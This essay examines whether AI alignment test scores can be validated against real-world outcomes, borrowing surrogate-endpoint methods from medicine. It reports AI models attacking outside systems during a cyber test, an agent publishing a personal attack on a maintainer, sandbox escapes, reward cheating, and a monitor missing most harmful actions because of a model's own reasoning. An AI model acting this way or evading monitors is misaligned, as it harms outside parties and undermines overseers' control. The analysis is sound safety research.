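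There is a good case for not judging the card too harshly, since it may well have been right about how Mythos 5 usually behaves. The July incident happened during a test in which UK AISI had asked for a cyberattack and removed the usual safeguards. The institute saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use. Agents do sometimes act against people outside tests. Anthropic describes one that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, but that was far less serious than the conduct in July.

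Tests can also rank models correctly without showing how often rare events will happen. In a later system card, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 as better aligned than Mythos 5, which agrees with UK AISI's results. Neither result puts a useful limit on how often Mythos 5.1 will do something disastrous. Even for Opus 5.5, which made no attacks in 300 runs, the true attack rate in those scenarios could be about 1 percent, and the runs are weaker evidence about other scenarios.

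Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Future models will probably do well on it, because developers now know to look for that failure. A good score will be reassuring about similar exercises, but much less so about situations nobody has thought to test.

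## Whether alignment measures can be validated against outcomes

When a developer changes how it trains a model and the alignment score improves, the developer would like to conclude that the model will behave better in real use. Medical researchers support the equivalent conclusion about a drug by showing that, across trials, effects on a marker predict effects on patients (a trial-level association). *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same standard to products built on language models. The paper is about commercial decisions, but the evidence it describes is also what a developer would need before relying on an alignment score.

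### Four kinds of validity

Schultzberg's main example is an AI agent that answers customers' support requests. Whenever the company changes the agent, it can run the new version on a stored set of requests and have an AI grader score the replies. The company wants customers' problems to stay solved, with no handoff to a human and no second request within seven days. It can measure that with an A/B test, a randomized trial in which some customers get the new version and others get the old one. A/B tests take time, so the company would like to know when the grader's score alone is enough.

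| Level | What has to hold | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader judges single replies as people would | Agreement between AI and human graders |
| Cross-system | The test ranks different models as people would | A benchmark's ranking against users' preferences |
| Unit | A change affects each user's outcome only through that user's score | Score and outcome for the same user |
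| Trial | The effect of a change on the score predicts its effect on the outcome | Many past changes, with both effects measured |

Companies usually check the first two, but the decision to skip an A/B test depends on trial-level validity. Schultzberg proves that unit-level validity, which is Prentice's condition, can hold without trial-level validity, and vice versa.

In the first half of the proof, each change raises the score by 1 or 2 points, and a separate coin flip determines whether the outcome gets better or worse by 1 point. Within any one change, the version users received affects their outcomes only through their scores, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. Yet the size of the score gain doesn't predict whether the outcome will improve. In the second half, every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, so the score effect predicts the outcome effect perfectly.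 But Prentice's condition fails because each user's score is a noisy reading, so even when the score is known, knowing which version the user received helps predict their outcome.

Trial-level analysis suits alignment because it needs only the average effect on test scores and the average effect on outcomes. Nobody could check Prentice's condition, because a simulated test and real use involve different conversations, so no single conversation has both a score and an outcome.

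### When to skip the experiment

A company can estimate trial-level R² from its past changes, but noise in both measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the support example, true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so the true effects make up 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 of the variation the company sees. For the outcome, the two variances are equal, which gives 0.5. If the R² between the true effects is 0.6, the company will observe

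0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that relied on the uncorrected 0.24 might discard a fairly good test. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error before calculating R².

The company uses the corrected figures to decide what to do with each change. It ships the change without an A/B test if the chance that the change fails to improve the outcome is at most 10 percent, drops it if the chance of an improvement is at most 10 percent, and otherwise runs the test. In the example, it ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02. The upper limit is what medicine calls the surrogate threshold effect. About 14 percent of changes pass the upper limit and 6 percent fall below the lower one, so even with an R² of 0.6 the company still has to test about four changes out of five.

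Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 experiments from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. An AI grader rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was clicks. The corrected R² was 0.023. A new headline would have had to score 134 points higher on a 100-point scale for anyone to be confident that it would get more clicks, so under the rule every change had to be tested in an experiment.

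The clearest headline isn't necessarily the most tempting, so this result is weak evidence about tests designed to measure the outcome they are supposed to predict. However, both measurements were fairly precise, which shows that a test can be reliable and still predict almost nothing. The rule also worked safely in this case, since a useless test led to more experiments rather than bad releases.

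### How relying on a test hides its failures

Once a company starts shipping high-scoring changes on the score alone, it stops measuring their outcomes. It keeps running experiments only on changes with middling scores, so if high scores stop predicting good outcomes, it has no data that would show this.

Schultzberg simulated a sudden shift of this kind, as could happen if developers found ways to raise the grader's score without helping customers. From the seventh round of releases on, once a gain in the score passed a certain size, larger gains went with worse outcomes. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose from about 6 percent before the shift to 31 percent after it, three times the promised limit. A monitor watching the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of the simulations.

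The remedy is to pick some high-scoring changes at random and run the experiment on them anyway. When the simulated company audited 40 percent of its shipped changes this way, it detected the shift 96 percent of the time, usually within three or four rounds of releases. The selection has to be random because a team that chose which changes to audit might pick the ones it already doubted.

### From products to alignment

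Applying this to alignment extrapolates from Schultzberg's paper. The intervention would be a change in training, such as adding a set of exercises. The surrogate effect would be the resulting change in an alignment score, and the outcome effect would be the change in how often the model does serious harm in real use. To estimate R², a developer would need to measure both effects for many training changes.

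Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a decision of this kind. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other left these out and penalized the model for asking the user unnecessary questions. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and later called removing the exercises a mistake.

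For a trial-level analysis, that is only half a data point. The company knows how the change affected the score, but nobody knows how the other version would have behaved in wide use, because it was never widely used. In a follow-up experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a 10-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That test result supports Anthropic's view of its mistake, but it doesn't measure behavior in wide use.

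Developers also create the blind spot that Schultzberg describes when they hold back models that do badly on tests. A developer could partly address it with random audits, giving an approved model to randomly chosen staff, leaving the rest on the old one, and monitoring both groups closely. But auditing rejected models would mean releasing systems the developer has reason to think are dangerous. Evaluators face a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that UK AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, which is clearly safer, but internet access also made the July conduct visible.

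### What makes alignment harder

Serious misconduct is rare, so reductions in it are hard to detect. If a training change halved a kind of misconduct that happens once in a million tasks, the usual formula for planning trials implies that a developer would need about 47 million tasks with each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. A large company might manage that for one change, but a trial-level analysis needs dozens of such comparisons. No sample of catastrophes would be acceptable, because even one would be too many.

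Researchers could count milder misconduct instead, but that count would only be another surrogate. Late in training, Anthropic's classifier flagged mild biased reasoning in 2.0 percent of Mythos 5's episodes and 2.5 percent of Mythos 5.1's. By that measure Mythos 5 looks slightly better, although it did much worse on tests for severe misconduct. The comparison is rough because the two models trained on different mixes of exercises.

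The Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, hopes to avoid sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure a model has learned, without needing an example of the failure. Researchers would then train the model to lower the estimate. If the method worked, it would address a problem that no amount of testing can. But it is still a research plan, and training a model to lower an estimate tends to make that estimate a less accurate measure of the real risk.

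A validated test applies only to the kind of change on which researchers validated it. Schultzberg shows how mixing kinds of change can mislead. In the example, small wording changes tend to have poor scores and poor outcomes, while upgrades to a new model tend to have good scores and good outcomes. Scores don't predict outcomes within either group, but pooling the groups can produce an R² of 0.81 because upgrades tend to do better on both. Schultzberg calls validation across different models the extreme case of this error.

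This is a serious problem for alignment because each generation of models may differ in kind from the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities or inclinations with scale among its limitations. A relationship that held across ten training changes to one model might not hold for the next model, and by the time researchers had checked, developers would probably have moved on to a newer one.

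Conduct may not be a single outcome. Anthropic measured how often eight Claude models misbehaved in two simulations it had built. One was of an unsolvable hacking exercise, and in the other a model could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of a secured environment. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is exactly zero. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to break out but took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of the hacking runs, a higher rate than five of the other seven models. Eight models are too few to rule out a real correlation, and Anthropic doubts that these tests rank models precisely. But if the two kinds of misconduct really are uncorrelated, no single alignment score could predict both well.

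A training change can also affect the measurement. In Schultzberg's support example, the grader is 3 percentage points worse at recognizing good replies from the new version than from the old one, so a true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. Testing on more requests makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. A model that became better at recognizing alignment tests could cause the opposite error by scoring higher with no change in conduct.

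### Searching transcripts for real incidents

Developers have records of what their models have done and can search them for harm that actually happened. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs of cyber tests and found three incidents in which models had gained access to outside systems. In August it realized that the search had missed some runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

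The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious.

These are real outcomes, so they are more valuable than another simulation. But the sources Anthropic names are its own tests, training runs and similar logs, not conversations with customers, so the search covered conduct in development more than in ordinary use. It would also have missed harm that left no sign of internet access. The search did find all four known incidents again, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Four incidents involving four different models are also far too few to show whether alignment scores predicted them.

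A model's own words can also affect whether a monitor notices the harm. Anthropic tested one of its regular monitors, a different system from the one used for the big search, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's stated reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A cancer drug has no comparable way to affect whether a death is recorded. Anyone using transcripts as outcome data would need to check that a drop in recorded incidents wasn't just the result of models explaining their actions more persuasively.

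### Planting a flaw

In an auditing game, one group of researchers deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the right answer, which isn't available in real use, the researchers can measure how often an auditing method succeeds.

It is hard to know whether auditors' success rate on planted flaws carries over to naturally occurring ones. Suppose auditors find 80 percent of planted flaws and never raise a false alarm. If a new model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the success rate carries over, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 2 percent. But if the auditors would find only 20 percent of naturally occurring flaws, a clean audit lowers it only to about 8 percent.

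Anthropic ran a simpler version of this check, in which the testers knew about the flaw. It deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards, then tested it in a simulation based on a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

So the test can detect at least one kind of bad model. But Mythos 5 was among the eight that scored zero, even though it had attacked real systems during its own incident. The simulation's instructions stated explicitly that exploiting unrelated weaknesses didn't count, which may have been enough to stop Mythos 5. The test therefore passed a planted-flaw check without being sensitive to the conduct that had caused real trouble a few months earlier.

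### Tests built from real use

A more direct approach builds tests from real traffic and compares the results with what happens after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes "deployment simulation" among the company's methods. In a simple version, a developer would have the new model answer a sample of past conversations in place of the old one and count the bad answers. After release, it would count the new model's bad answers in real conversations. Repeating this for many releases would produce the pairs of predictions and outcomes that a validation study needs.

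Tests built from real users' conversations should also be harder for a model to recognize as tests. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change what happens next, so someone has to simulate the results. The method works best for common failures. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 should appear about ten times, while one that occurs once in a million has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing. A developer could learn a lot about flattery or false claims this way, but much less about rare acts of sabotage.

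### Outside review

Anthropic's risk report cites its alignment tests as one of four reasons to think that its models don't have a severe hidden flaw that affects their behavior generally. The company judges that each reason alone makes such a flaw "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining the reasons makes sense if they are independent. But another of the four is experience with earlier models, which would look equally reassuring if the tests used on those models missed the same kinds of flaw as the current tests.

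Outside reviewers can examine reasoning like this. In October, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A commentary published a week later, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes METR as questioning the report's methodology.

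Reviewers sometimes challenge a company's conclusions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a different danger, that of AI automating research, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, with much greater access to data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

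A review can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. It can't supply outcome data that nobody has collected, though it can prompt a company to look harder. Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR when it discovered the gap in its first search, which led it to the fourth incident.

### Better than nothing, or worse?

Supporters of current tests can reply that developers have to choose between versions of a model whether or not anyone has validated the scores. They can cite the Mythos 5 decision, in which the version that Anthropic now thinks it should have released scored better on the tests, but the company discounted the difference because it was small. One case in hindsight isn't much evidence, but an imperfect test appears to have been a better guide than staff preferences in this one. OpenAI argues more generally that "we cannot claim progress in alignment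 without being able to measure it".

The opposing worry is that a number invites more trust than it deserves. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that companies use benchmark scores for agents to justify releases, safety certificates and claims of legal compliance. Errors also accumulate between the test and the score. If the choice of tasks loses 30 percent of the information about the property of interest, the simulation loses 20 percent of the rest, and the grading loses 25 percent of what remains, then

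0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

so less than half is left. Caban offers this as a rough model, not a theorem, and nobody has measured all three losses for any of the benchmarks he examined. But the individual problems are real. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. An analysis of almost 195,000 public benchmark questions found none about evading human oversight, copying itself or developing AI autonomously, the abilities that matter most for losing control of a system. Someone who knew only that a model had done well on those benchmarks could easily feel safer without having learned anything about those dangers.

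Caban doesn't conclude that the tests are worthless, and the two positions are mostly about different decisions. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs a test that is right more often than the developer's other sources of advice, but declaring the chosen version safe requires knowing how often it will do serious harm. A test can be good enough for the first decision and useless for the second. A bad result is also easier to act on than a good one, because a good result is reassuring only to the extent that there is evidence the test would have detected the problem.
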